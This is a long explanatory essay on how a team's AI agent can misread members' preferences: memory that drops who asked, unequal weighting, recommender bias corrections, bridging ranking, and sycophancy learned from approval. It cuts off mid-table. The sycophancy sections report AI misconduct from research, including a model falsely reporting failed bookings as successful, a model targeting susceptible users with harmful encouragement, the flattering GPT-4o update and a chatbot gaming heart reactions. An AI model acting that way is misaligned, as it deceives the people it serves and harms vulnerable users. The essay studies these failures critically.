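An agent most easily loses track of who asked for what when it saves something to shared memory. Suppose Deniz tells the agent, "Put the action items first, please." The agent does so and saves the note "Put action items first in summaries." The note leaves out Deniz's name and that he was talking about one summary. The next day, Priya gets a summary with the action items first. She would have preferred the decisions first but doesn't think it's worth mentioning. A month later, the agent tidies its notes, finds several summaries in this format and no complaints, and rewrites the note as "The team likes action items first."

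Each step in this sequence is reasonable, but the result is a false statement about six people based on a request from one. The agent can't correct it by reasoning, because the note doesn't record who made the request. It can't tell that the preference should lapse if Deniz leaves the team, or that he is the person to ask about an exception. If it saved three anonymous notes on separate occasions, it also can't tell that all three came from Deniz, so it may count him three times. The Princeton students stopped allowing for the source of an opinion after a few minutes' distraction, but an agent can lose the source as soon as it writes the note.

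Experiments confirm that preferences survive poorly in shared memory, though they don't test this whole sequence. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) had seven AI agents work for five simulated users, mostly on programming and spreadsheet tasks. Only in the first of three rounds did each user ask for documents with a certain filename, date format and section order, and without a certain kind of markup. The researchers then checked how often the agents still followed these preferences and how much memory helped with the tasks.

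| Type of memory | Gain in tasks passed | Preferences followed in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11% |
| One store shared by everyone | 11.5 points | 11% |
| A separate store for each pair of user and agent | 4.3 points | 80% |
| Four levels of sharing | 12.8 to 16.3 points | 80% to 90% |

The shared store was useful for know-how, such as how to get around a software bug, but it kept users' preferences no better than having no memory. It could label each preference with the user's name, but by default the system didn't pass it the parts of conversations that contained personal details. When Wang and colleagues included those parts, the share of preferences that agents followed rose to only 15%, and 5.5% of checks found one user's preference in memory that another user could read.

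The researchers' own system sorts each lesson by who should see it: one user with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, or everyone. The sorting matters because a preference, unlike know-how, usually helps only the person who holds it. In another test, when the researchers gave agents the wrong user's personal notes, the agents passed about as many tasks as before but followed only about a quarter of the right user's preferences.

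The system has no level for a team, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a team's knowledge fits neither a personal store nor a universal one. The simulated users also never had to share a document. So the experiment supports keeping Priya's taste in summaries separate from Deniz's, but it provides little guidance for writing a summary they will both read.

Adding names to notes doesn't always stop an agent from acting on the wrong person's preferences. *Learning From Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested personal agents that could look up other users' preferences as well as their own user's. The system labeled every preference with its owner and told the agent to treat other people's as weak hints. The researchers examined failed tasks in which an agent had seen other users' preferences. They confirmed that the agent had wrongly applied one of those preferences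 in 3.5% of 6,809 failures on service tasks and 3.4% of 4,904 failures on coding tasks. On the coding tasks, the rate ranged from 0.3% for DeepSeek v4-flash to 10.7% for Gemma 4-26B.

That share is small, and it would be even smaller if measured against all tasks, although the researchers counted only clear cases. A bigger problem appeared when they changed how the agent searched its memory. At first, the system reserved seven of the ten results in each search for the current user's preferences. When it instead picked the ten entries most similar to the task, fewer than two on average belonged to the current user, and performance fell.

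The same crowding could happen within a team. If each of Deniz's nine cues becomes a separate note, a search for "team updates" may return mostly notes about Deniz and miss Priya's. Labeling every note with the correct name wouldn't prevent this repetition. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the agent look up only the current user's preferences, which works for a personal assistant but not for an agent that has to plan a meeting for six people. A team's agent could instead keep one entry per person for each question and update it whenever that person says something new. For the daily call, the entries would show that Mara proposed it, Deniz supports it, Priya wants a written note, Tom gave a thumbs-up, and Lena and Omar haven't said anything.

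In a channel where anyone can read the agent's notes, such a list puts each person's name next to an opinion they may have mentioned only in passing, and some people will become more guarded as a result. The agent should probably include only what people said openly in that channel. It also doesn't need a list for every small matter, since it can note that a formatting request came from Deniz and apply it only to his summaries.

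### When some people should count for more

Some people's views may still deserve more weight than others'. Deniz may post about the call nine times because it matters a lot to him, and an agent that counts each person once loses that information. Senior people have often seen similar plans fail, so someone who has run three teams may be right about daily calls when four less experienced colleagues are wrong.

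On questions with a right answer, there is even a formula for unequal weights. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, considered a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If the members judge independently and neither option is likelier to be correct at the outset, the group does best by giving each person the weight

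**w = ln(p / (1 − p))**

where *p* is the probability that this person is right and ln is the natural logarithm. Someone who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One person of the first sort should therefore outvote three of the second, whose combined weight is 1.22. A person who does no better than a coin flip gets no weight at all.

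This is a good argument against strict equality, but it doesn't support counting cues. The formula doesn't include how many messages someone sends or their job title. It also assumes independent judgments. If Tom merely goes along with Mara, his vote contains no information beyond hers and should add nothing.

The agent would therefore need evidence of how often people are right, and the best source is a track record on similar questions. Suppose Deniz has made 30 predictions about whether database changes would cause trouble, and 15 were right. Tom has made 10, and 8 were right. Deniz has made more correct predictions, but a larger share of Tom's were right. Ten predictions are too few for the agent to treat Tom's 80% accuracy as settled, but they are a better guide than who talks more about databases.

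A team could also have everyone write down an answer privately before a discussion, then check whether the people who talk most were right more often. How much people talk is a sign of knowledge only if they were, and in Anderson and Kilduff's math groups they were not. Private answers are also closer to the independent judgments the formula requires, because people write them before they have a chance to defer.

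Most teams won't keep such records, but the agent can find some weaker evidence in the channel. Expertise is usually limited to certain subjects, so if Deniz says as much about databases and legal contracts as about meetings, that suggests Deniz talks a lot in general. The agent can also count reasons instead of messages. Deniz's nine cues may contain one reason or none, while Mara's single story about the unread update gives the team a reason to consider. Somebody could also judge the reasons with the names removed, to see whether an argument persuades people on its merits or because of who made it.

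How much people care requires different evidence, because a person can care deeply about something without knowing much about it. It helps to compare people's messages with their own habits. If Deniz usually posts eight messages about any proposal he likes, nine messages about the call are not unusual for him. If Priya hardly ever comments on how the team organizes itself, her two messages may signal a strong preference. In the invented team, the number of cues is a poor guide to strength of feeling. Deniz rates the call 5 points above the note and gives nine cues for it, while Tom rates the note 7 points above the call and gives no cues for it.

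The choice between a call and a note depends partly on facts, such as whether people would read the notes, and Mara's experience should carry extra weight on those. It also depends on how six people like to spend part of their day, and Lena knows better than anyone else how much she dislikes calls.

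## Evidence from recommender systems on correcting the bias

Counting each person once still leaves the daily call (A) ahead of the written note (B) by 3 to 1, because Lena and Omar show nothing and Tom's thumbs-up counts for the wrong option. Recommender systems, the software that predicts which films, songs or products each customer will like, have similar gaps in their data. Most customers never rate most of what a company offers, so the software has to work from what people happen to watch, buy or click. Researchers have developed statistical corrections for these gaps, and some work well. An agent could try them on a channel if it records who gave which cue.

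### Separating preference from confidence

Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a recommender for a digital television service. They used four weeks of records of the programs played on about 300,000 set-top boxes, without any ratings. Such records don't show dislikes, because a household that never watched a program may dislike it or may not know it exists. Watching a program doesn't prove that someone liked it either, since people fall asleep in front of the television.

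Their method turns each record into two numbers. The first is a guess at preference, which is 1 if the household watched the program and 0 if it didn't. The second is the confidence in that guess:

**c = 1 + αr**

Here *r* is how many times the household watched the program, and α controls how fast confidence grows with *r*. The researchers got good results with α = 40. If a household watches a program once, its preference is 1 with a confidence of 41. If it never watches the program, its preference is 0 with a confidence of 1. So not watching counts as very weak evidence of dislike.

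The system then gives each household a list of numbers, *x*, and each program a list, *y*. It predicts a preference by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results, written *x·y*. It chooses the lists that make this total as small as possible:

**Σ c · (preference − x·y)² + a penalty for large numbers in the lists**

Households with similar habits get similar lists, so the system can recommend a program that a household has never watched. To test the system, the researchers ranked programs for each household, leaving out any it had already seen. They then checked how far down the list the programs it watched the following week appeared.

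| Method | Average position in the list (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random order | 50% |
| Most popular programs first | 16.5% |
| Treating viewing counts as strength of preference | 13.4% |
| Preference without confidence | 10.5% |
| Preference with confidence | 8.6% |

In the invented team, Deniz's nine cues for the call would give a preference of 1 with a confidence of 361. That should make the agent surer that Deniz likes calls, but it doesn't mean that he likes them nine times as much as someone who gave one cue, or that he should have more say. If the agent mistakenly counted the confidence scores as votes, the call would win by 523 to 81, and Deniz would supply 69% of the winning total.

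The researchers also allowed for people who leave the television on. They gave the third program after a channel change half its normal weight, and later programs even less. An agent could similarly give full weight to Deniz's first message in a thread and less to his follow-ups.

However, the method is little help in inferring what Lena wants. She has shown no support for the call or the note, so her silence is equally weak evidence against both. The television system could fill such gaps by comparing a household with thousands of others, but the agent can compare Lena only with her five colleagues, three of whom appear to like calls.

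### Opinions that are missing for a reason

Many statistical methods assume that ratings are missing at random, meaning that whether a rating is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. If people's opinions affect whether they give a rating, the ratings are missing not at random, and the average of the visible ratings can be badly wrong.

In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) asked users of Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio service to rate ten randomly chosen songs, then compared those ratings with ones the same people had given during normal use. The random songs received far fewer four-star and five-star ratings. When someone had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings mostly agreed, so the difference arose because people had mainly rated songs they liked during normal use.

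From 400 of these users, the researchers estimated how likely an opinion was to appear in the service's records:

| Opinion of a song | Chance that it appears as a rating |
|---|---|
| One star | 1.4% |
| Two stars | 1.1% |
| Three stars | 2.7% |
| Four stars | 6.3% |
| Five stars | 22.5% |

A program that ignored this pattern was wrong by an average of 1.21 stars when it predicted ratings of random songs. Building these percentages into the program cut the error to 0.71. The program improved much less when the researchers gave it the percentages as a starting point and let it adjust them, because it tended to estimate that nearly all the missing ratings were twos. The large improvement therefore depended on having asked people about songs they hadn't chosen.

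People's own accounts wouldn't have been a good substitute. In the survey, 78% said they rated songs they hated "very often", but one-star opinions were rarely recorded. One likely reason is that the service adapts to people's tastes, so they seldom hear songs they hate. Omar might likewise honestly tell the agent that he speaks up when he objects, without noticing how rarely he is in a conversation where he could.

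### Giving more weight to rare responses

Knowing how likely people are to show an opinion makes it possible to correct for the opinions they don't show. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) does this with inverse-propensity scoring, which divides each visible observation by its chance of being visible. If only a quarter of one-star opinions appear, each visible one counts four times.

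They use this to estimate a recommender's average error over every possible pair of a user and an item:

**estimated average error = (1 / (U · I)) · Σ (δ / P)**

*U* is the number of users and *I* is the number of items. The sum covers only user-item pairs with a visible rating, δ is the prediction error for each pair, and *P* is the probability that the pair's rating would be visible. The estimate is exactly right on average over many repetitions if every *P* is correct and greater than zero. *P* must be greater than zero because a system can't give more weight to an opinion it never sees.

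When Schnabel and colleagues trained a recommender with this correction on the Yahoo data, its average error on randomly chosen songs fell from 1.15 stars to 0.81. They had set aside 5% of the random ratings to estimate the probabilities. In a second test, 290 paid workers each searched an online shop for a coat, then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. The error fell only from 0.92 to 0.86.

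For the coats, the researchers estimated the probabilities from characteristics such as a person's age group, the type of coat and whether the shop had promoted it, rather than from random ratings. This assumes that, when those characteristics are the same, how much people like a coat doesn't affect whether they rate it. In a team, the agent would have to assume that, given Lena's job and the topic, her silence has nothing to do with disliking the call. But the agent needs to find out whether the two are connected.

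### Applying the correction to the invented team

For a choice between two options, the same method gives

**estimated supporters of an option = Σ (1 / P)**

where the sum covers everyone who shows support for that option, and *P* is the response propensity of people who hold that view. Suppose people who agree with Mara always show it. The result then depends on how often people who disagree with her do so:

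| How often opponents of Mara's view show it | Estimated supporters of A | Estimated supporters of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 3 | 1 | A |
| 40% of the time | 3 | 2.5 | A |
| One-third of the time | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| A quarter of the time | 3 | 4 | B |

The written note leads only if fewer than one in three opponents speak up. The agent can't get that rate from the cues, because the channel would look the same if Lena and Omar liked the call and hadn't mentioned it. Research on employee silence doesn't supply the figure either.

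The last row also adds up to seven people in a team of six, which can happen because the method is right only on average. If a team has four opponents and each independently speaks up a quarter of the time, the agent counts each one who speaks as four. There is a 32% chance that none speaks, and the agent would then estimate that the team has no opponents. There is a 42% chance that exactly one speaks, which gives the correct estimate of four, and a 26% chance that two or more speak, which gives eight or more. Schnabel and colleagues also describe a more stable version that divides by the total of the weights. It would put support for the note at 57% instead of counting a seventh person, but the same option would still lead.

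The agent can do better by using the list of members. If the call's supporters really do always show their view, Lena and Omar must be opponents, and the count is 3 to 3. The note can't get ahead because Tom is still counted as a supporter of the call. The note leads in the last row partly by accident, because the weighting adds a fourth supporter who doesn't exist instead of counting Tom, the real one.

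No choice of *P* will fix this, because the correction changes the weight of a visible opinion without changing how the agent interprets it.

Weighting Priya's view by four also counts it as the view of three people who haven't said anything. Lena and Omar do agree with her, but another silent colleague might want a weekly call or have no opinion. And if people learn that the agent gives dissent extra weight, they have a reason to exaggerate their disagreement.

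A team could estimate *P* as the radio study did, by holding private votes on a random selection of proposals and checking which opinions had already appeared in the channel. Suppose the votes reveal 30 objections, of which people had voiced 9. The estimate is 30%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 48%, so the agent can't tell whether the true figure is above or below one-third. The rate probably also differs between a proposal from Mara and a question about bullet points.

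Recommender researchers haven't solved this problem either. The 2020 survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* describes how to obtain suitable probabilities as an open question and notes that several kinds of bias usually occur together. More encouragingly, Schnabel and colleagues found in simulations that correcting with even poor estimates of *P* worked at least as well as not correcting. But those simulations had 944 users and 1,683 films, so errors in individual cases could average out, whereas in the team, one person's decision to speak can change which option wins.

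### How recommendations change the evidence

A recommender also influences the behavior it learns from. If it mostly suggests popular films, people watch them, and the new viewing records make those films look even more popular. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated this process and found its effects were generally stronger for users in the minority group. *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) describes 20 rounds of such a simulation, using the MovieLens film ratings and three algorithms. The algorithms differed in how popular their first recommendations were, but the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds with all three, and majority tastes could eventually crowd out those of the minority.

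These were simulated reactions to recommendations, so the results don't show how quickly real tastes would converge. But the same mechanism could easily appear in a channel. Suppose the agent sets up the daily call and each call gets two polite thumbs-ups. After 20 calls, the count of cues has grown from 13–2 to 53–2 in favor of the call. The count for the written note stays at 2 because there are no notes for anyone to react to.

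The agent should therefore treat reactions to its own choices as a different kind of evidence from preferences people expressed beforehand. A two-week trial of written notes would also help by letting people react to both options, although Tom might still be polite about whichever one Mara had proposed.

### Engagement and what people say they want

Social media companies have far more reactions to learn from than any team does, but more data doesn't establish what the reactions mean. Many companies rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent reading. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with what people said they wanted to see.

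In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm selected and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated both sets mixed together. The algorithm's selection expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets normally vary). It was also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each.

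People liked the algorithm's selection slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement did contain some information about what they wanted. But they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, so engagement was a worse guide on the subject where people disagreed most.

The researchers then reordered the roughly 20 tweets by whether each person wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry, partisan and hostile, mostly because people chose fewer tweets from political opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The pool was small and the engagement algorithm had selected half of it, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might get a different result.

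This supports having a workplace agent ask people what they want, but also suggests a limit to giving everyone exactly that. If Mara asks for summaries without complaints about the call, following her request can make it harder for her to learn that most of her team would rather not have the call.

A more recent study suggests that the type of reaction also matters. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, examined the feeds of 715 Americans on X (formerly Twitter). Posts from accounts people followed tended to reflect their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, while the values the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them, with a correlation of −0.15. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies didn't, and Democrats' replies tended to conflict slightly with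 their values.

Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but X can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so people who argue with a post may be shown more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether this causes the mismatch, and their evidence on individual reactions comes from 961 events involving 149 people. Still, an agent that treated a long thread as a sign of enthusiasm would make a similar mistake, because Priya's objections to the call would lengthen the thread and make the call look more popular.

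A platform can also directly reduce the influence of its most active users. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of Bluesky, another social network, around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned users a feed that ranked posts by engagement, showed the newest posts first, or gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts.

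Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed showed people about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more afterward. It also made them underestimate how inappropriate others found toxic posts. The third feed showed people fewer toxic posts than the engagement feed did and made their beliefs about what others found appropriate more accurate. After the election, its users also enjoyed the platform more than users of the engagement feed did.

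The third feed changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from limiting frequent posters. It does show that a system can reduce their influence without first estimating how likely each person is to respond. For the invented team, the nearest equivalent is to count each person once. The effect on people's beliefs is also relevant, because if the agent's summaries mostly repeat what Deniz says, Tom may become more convinced that he is the only one who dislikes calls.

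### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. The largest example is Community Notes on X, where users write short corrections to misleading posts and other users rate how helpful they are. X publishes a correction only if it gets enough approval across different viewpoints. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after an earlier version of the feature, set out the model:

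**predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The general tendency of raters to find corrections helpful |
| iᵤ | How generous this rater is |
| iₙ | How helpful the correction seems after allowing for viewpoints |
| fᵤ | The rater's viewpoint, as a position on a line |
| fₙ | The correction's position on the same line |

The system finds the positions that best explain who rated what as helpful, without using any data on people's politics. The last term raises the predicted rating when a rater and a correction are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. X decides whether to publish a correction mainly by its *iₙ*, which had to reach 0.40 in the 2022 version.

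Agreement across viewpoints raises *iₙ* because the system penalizes large values of *iₙ* five times as heavily as large values of *fₙ*, so the model explains ratings by viewpoint where it can. Suppose ten people with viewpoints fixed at +1 or −1 all rate a correction 1, and the model would otherwise predict 0.5 for each. If all ten are at +1, the model can explain most of their approval by moving *fₙ* toward their side, and *iₙ* reaches only 0.08. If five are at +1 and five at −1, moving *fₙ* to explain one group's approval makes the other's harder to explain. The model has to raise *iₙ* instead, to 0.49, which passes the threshold.

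In a survey, Wojcik and colleagues compared this approach with a simple rule that chose a correction only if at least 84% of raters found it helpful. People who saw corrections chosen by the simple rule were 22% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw none. People who saw corrections chosen by the bridging method were 41% less likely to agree. Both Republicans and Democrats found the bridging method's corrections more helpful, and the improvement was larger among Republicans.

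Later research suggests that published corrections work. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that posts got fewer reposts, likes, replies and views once a correction appeared. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* estimates that displaying a correction reduces further sharing by 61.2%, although the correction may arrive after a post has spread widely.

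Most corrections proposed on X are never shown. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), X displayed 10.0% of 437,396 proposed corrections between November 2022 and July 2024, and 30.2% of those later disappeared. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites research in which 91% of posts with a proposed correction never got one that raters found helpful enough to display, and notes that accurate corrections are least likely to succeed on the most polarizing subjects. Unlike a platform, which can leave a post uncorrected, a team that needs a way to keep itself informed has to choose one even if its members disagree.

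The model's single line may also be too simple. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely independent of politics, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated corrections that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement along this second division and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the most divisive corrections may have been less helpful, but a single line hides the support they had from one side of the second division. A team can also have several divisions. Mara and Deniz may agree about meetings but disagree about how much legal checking a document needs.

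Even the right model needs enough raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.76% of corrections written in Greek, compared with 10.85% worldwide. When they held the number of ratings per correction constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%. Greek corrections were published less often because too few people had rated them, not because the rule treated them worse. A team of six will always have this problem. Community Notes requires at least five ratings before it considers a correction, and only four people on the invented team have shown any view about updates.

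If the agent did have everyone's ratings, bridging would also change how much each person counts. A simplified version would average the ratings within each camp and then average the two results. With Mara and Deniz in one camp and the other four in the second, the written note scores 6.1, the daily call 5.8 and the weekly call 5.1. The note still wins, but it leads the daily call by about 0.4 points, compared with 2.2 when each person counts equally. Averaging by camp protects a minority from being ignored, but it gives two people as much say as the other four.

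An agent can use the same idea without the model. If Priya and Deniz usually disagree about how the team should work but both like a new summary format, that is better evidence that the team wants it than approval from Deniz and Mara, who usually agree. But the agent would have to know how often people really disagree, which their public behavior may hide. If Tom always supports Mara in public, the agent will assume he agrees with her, and if he finally objects to one of her proposals, it may mistake his honest opinion for an exception.

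### How a team differs from an audience

People choose what to watch on television mostly for themselves, not to please whoever recommended it. In a team, people see one another's reactions and adjust their own. If Omar sees Priya object to the call, he may find it easier to object too, or decide that she has already made the point. Inverse-propensity scoring can still be right on average when responses depend on each other, but its results can vary more, and six people already provide very little data.

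Mistakes also have different consequences. If a recommender suggests a film Lena dislikes, she can skip it without affecting anyone else. The recommender can make many such mistakes and still be useful, so researchers judge it by its average error. The agent makes one decision about the daily call, and that decision applies to all six people. A method that lowers the average error over thousands of films may still get this one decision wrong.

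*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) describes agreement in Community Notes as the product of an algorithm, not of direct deliberation. Mara's team has a large advantage because its members can talk to each other, and the agent knows who hasn't given a view. The agent can therefore use the arithmetic to decide whether to ask, without relying on it to choose the winner. For the daily call, two plausible guesses about how often people object put different options in the lead, which is another reason to ask.

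## Whether learning from approval makes the agent flatter the team

Statistical corrections change how much each reaction counts, but they don't help if the agent has started writing whatever gets a good reaction. Suppose Mara gives a thumbs-up to a summary that leaves out Priya's two requests for a written note, and doesn't react to one that includes them. An agent that learns from this will leave out Priya's requests next time, because it has learned what Mara enjoys reading rather than what she needs to know.

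### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy means pleasing people at the expense of accuracy or their considered interests. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and separates deference to a person's opinions from flattery of the person. A model can do either openly, or through tone, emphasis and omission. If Deniz wrongly claims that the team agreed on a daily call last month and the agent confirms it, the agent is agreeing openly. If it gives Deniz four reasons for the call and one against, it takes his side without saying so.

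Of the 70 papers, 44 covered open agreement with errors of fact or logic, and only 16 covered slanted answers on matters of opinion. Whether to hold a daily call is a matter of opinion, so this team should worry more about slanted answers, even though researchers have studied them less.

A model can also show one form of sycophancy without another, so an agent that never compliments anyone may still drop Priya's objection. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one benchmark and the least on another. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreeing with a false claim from praising the user, and Ye and colleagues cite evidence that researchers can adjust the two independently inside a model.

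*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) treats agreement as a fault only when a model endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. The agent should still believe Priya when she says she likes short summaries.

### Why agreeable answers get better reactions

Training on approval makes well-received answers more likely, so it can produce sycophancy even if no one wants it. If people react better to answers that agree with them, the model drifts toward agreeing with them whether or not they are right. Memory can produce the same effect more directly. For example, the agent notes that Mara liked a summary that mentioned no disputes, reads the note the next day, and writes another summary like it.

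Much of the early evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found sycophancy in five AI assistants and evidence that people comparing two answers may prefer the one that agrees with them even when it isn't more truthful. That preference looks weaker in later work. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of such comparisons and found that the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

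It also depended on who was judging. On mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection designed to represent diverse values across five countries. Coworkers reacting to an agent are probably more like the Chatbot Arena voters, because they often judge answers to their own requests.

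In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when people would leave a heart emoji on a reply from Meta's chatbot, which happened about once in every thousand replies. They gave those predictions different weights in training the chatbot and tested the results on live users. With a moderate weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and a separate helpfulness score fell by 4%. With a higher weight, hearts rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

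The retrained chatbots sounded more cheerful, but they also tried to end conversations. People often leave a heart when a chat ends on a friendly note, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In the most heavily trained version, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. Han and colleagues studied hearts and helpfulness, not agreement with false claims, but the chatbot had clearly learned what earns a heart as well as what people want.

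People can also rate a less reliable assistant higher. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with the unmodified model. Two hundred people each discussed three policy topics with one version and rated it. In separate tests without human participants, they measured how often each version gave the right answer after a user repeatedly pushed a wrong one, and how often it told each side of the same conflict that it wasn't at fault.

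| Version | Right answer after pressure | Told both sides they weren't at fault | Respect rating compared with the objective version (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | – |
| Unmodified | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 |

People were also less satisfied with the objective version. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the unmodified model. The instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the objective version mainly for its manner.

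### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. In some cases, OpenAI also saw a user's saved memories add to the effect, but it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

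Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the model partly on approval, then relied partly on approval to decide that the model was fine. A workplace agent could go wrong in the same way, because if thumbs-ups determine what it writes in its notes, more thumbs-ups can't show that the notes are right.

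This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It is good evidence that approval data can contribute to sycophancy in a product that hundreds of millions of people use, but it doesn't show how much the data contributed.

### Models that learned whom to mislead

Six months earlier, researchers had produced more extreme behavior in a simulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip. (As with polite thanks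 for failed work, the users could judge only what they saw.)

In another setting, users told the model about an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Williams and colleagues made some users respond well to encouragement and others to sound advice. When only 2% of users wanted encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their background information and encourage them, while it gave everyone else sound advice. At first the background information described the 2% as gullible or dependent, but the model still learned to target them without those descriptions. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

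The model is old and small by current standards, and the researchers designed the susceptible users to reward harm, so the results don't indicate how often real products do this. But they show that one model can learn to treat people differently according to what each of them rewards, and that its average behavior can hide this. An agent that is frank with five members of a team and flatters the sixth may look fine in a test that averages its behavior across the team.

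### When remembered preferences distort later answers

Current workplace agents learn about a team mainly through context and memory, so sycophancy through memory is the more immediate concern.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with messages that invited inappropriate agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. But earlier conversation about a person's life and views raised the rate by about two points even when that person wasn't the user. A long conversation about math and science slightly lowered it. A team's channel contains plenty of personal conversation, so it might have a similar effect, although the study's profiles and conversations were synthetic.

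The effect varies by model and type of context. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that users' past interactions increased agreement by 25% for Llama 4 Scout, while their memory profiles made no significant difference. Neither made a significant difference for GPT 5.1.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agents ignore a remembered preference when they should. One of its five tasks concerns scope, or whether a preference applies to the current request. A user who likes concise writing may need a team report that covers detailed requirements, and a user who always takes the cheapest route may be planning a trip with tired parents, one of whom has bad knees. In both cases the user does have the preference, but the result also affects other people.

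On this task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly followed the user's preference in 17% of cases when it could see the full conversation history, and in 15% to 22% with seven different memory systems. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 25% with the full history and 23% to 57% with the memory systems. These rates don't cover shared work alone, because some cases involved a change of circumstances instead of other people. Each agent also had just one user. In a channel where one member's standing instruction applies to everyone, the agent has even less information about when that person's preferences shouldn't apply.

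With three of the memory systems, Qwen3-8B had retrieved the relevant information in just over 60% of the cases it got wrong, so forgetting wasn't the main problem. An agent might therefore find both Deniz's request for brief summaries and the rule that project reports must list every open risk, and still leave out the risks.

### Flattery when colleagues disagree

The experiments above had one user per conversation, so applying their results to a group is partly inference. In a group, pleasing one colleague can displease another, and the agent has to choose whom to please.

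It might please whoever reacts most. Take the made-up response rates for the invented team from the discussion of silence and reactions, and assume that Deniz and Lena never give a thumbs-up to something they dislike. The gain is the average number of extra thumbs-ups the agent gets by pleasing that person:

| Person | Thumbs-up if pleased | Thumbs-up if displeased | Gain from pleasing them |
|---|---|---|---|
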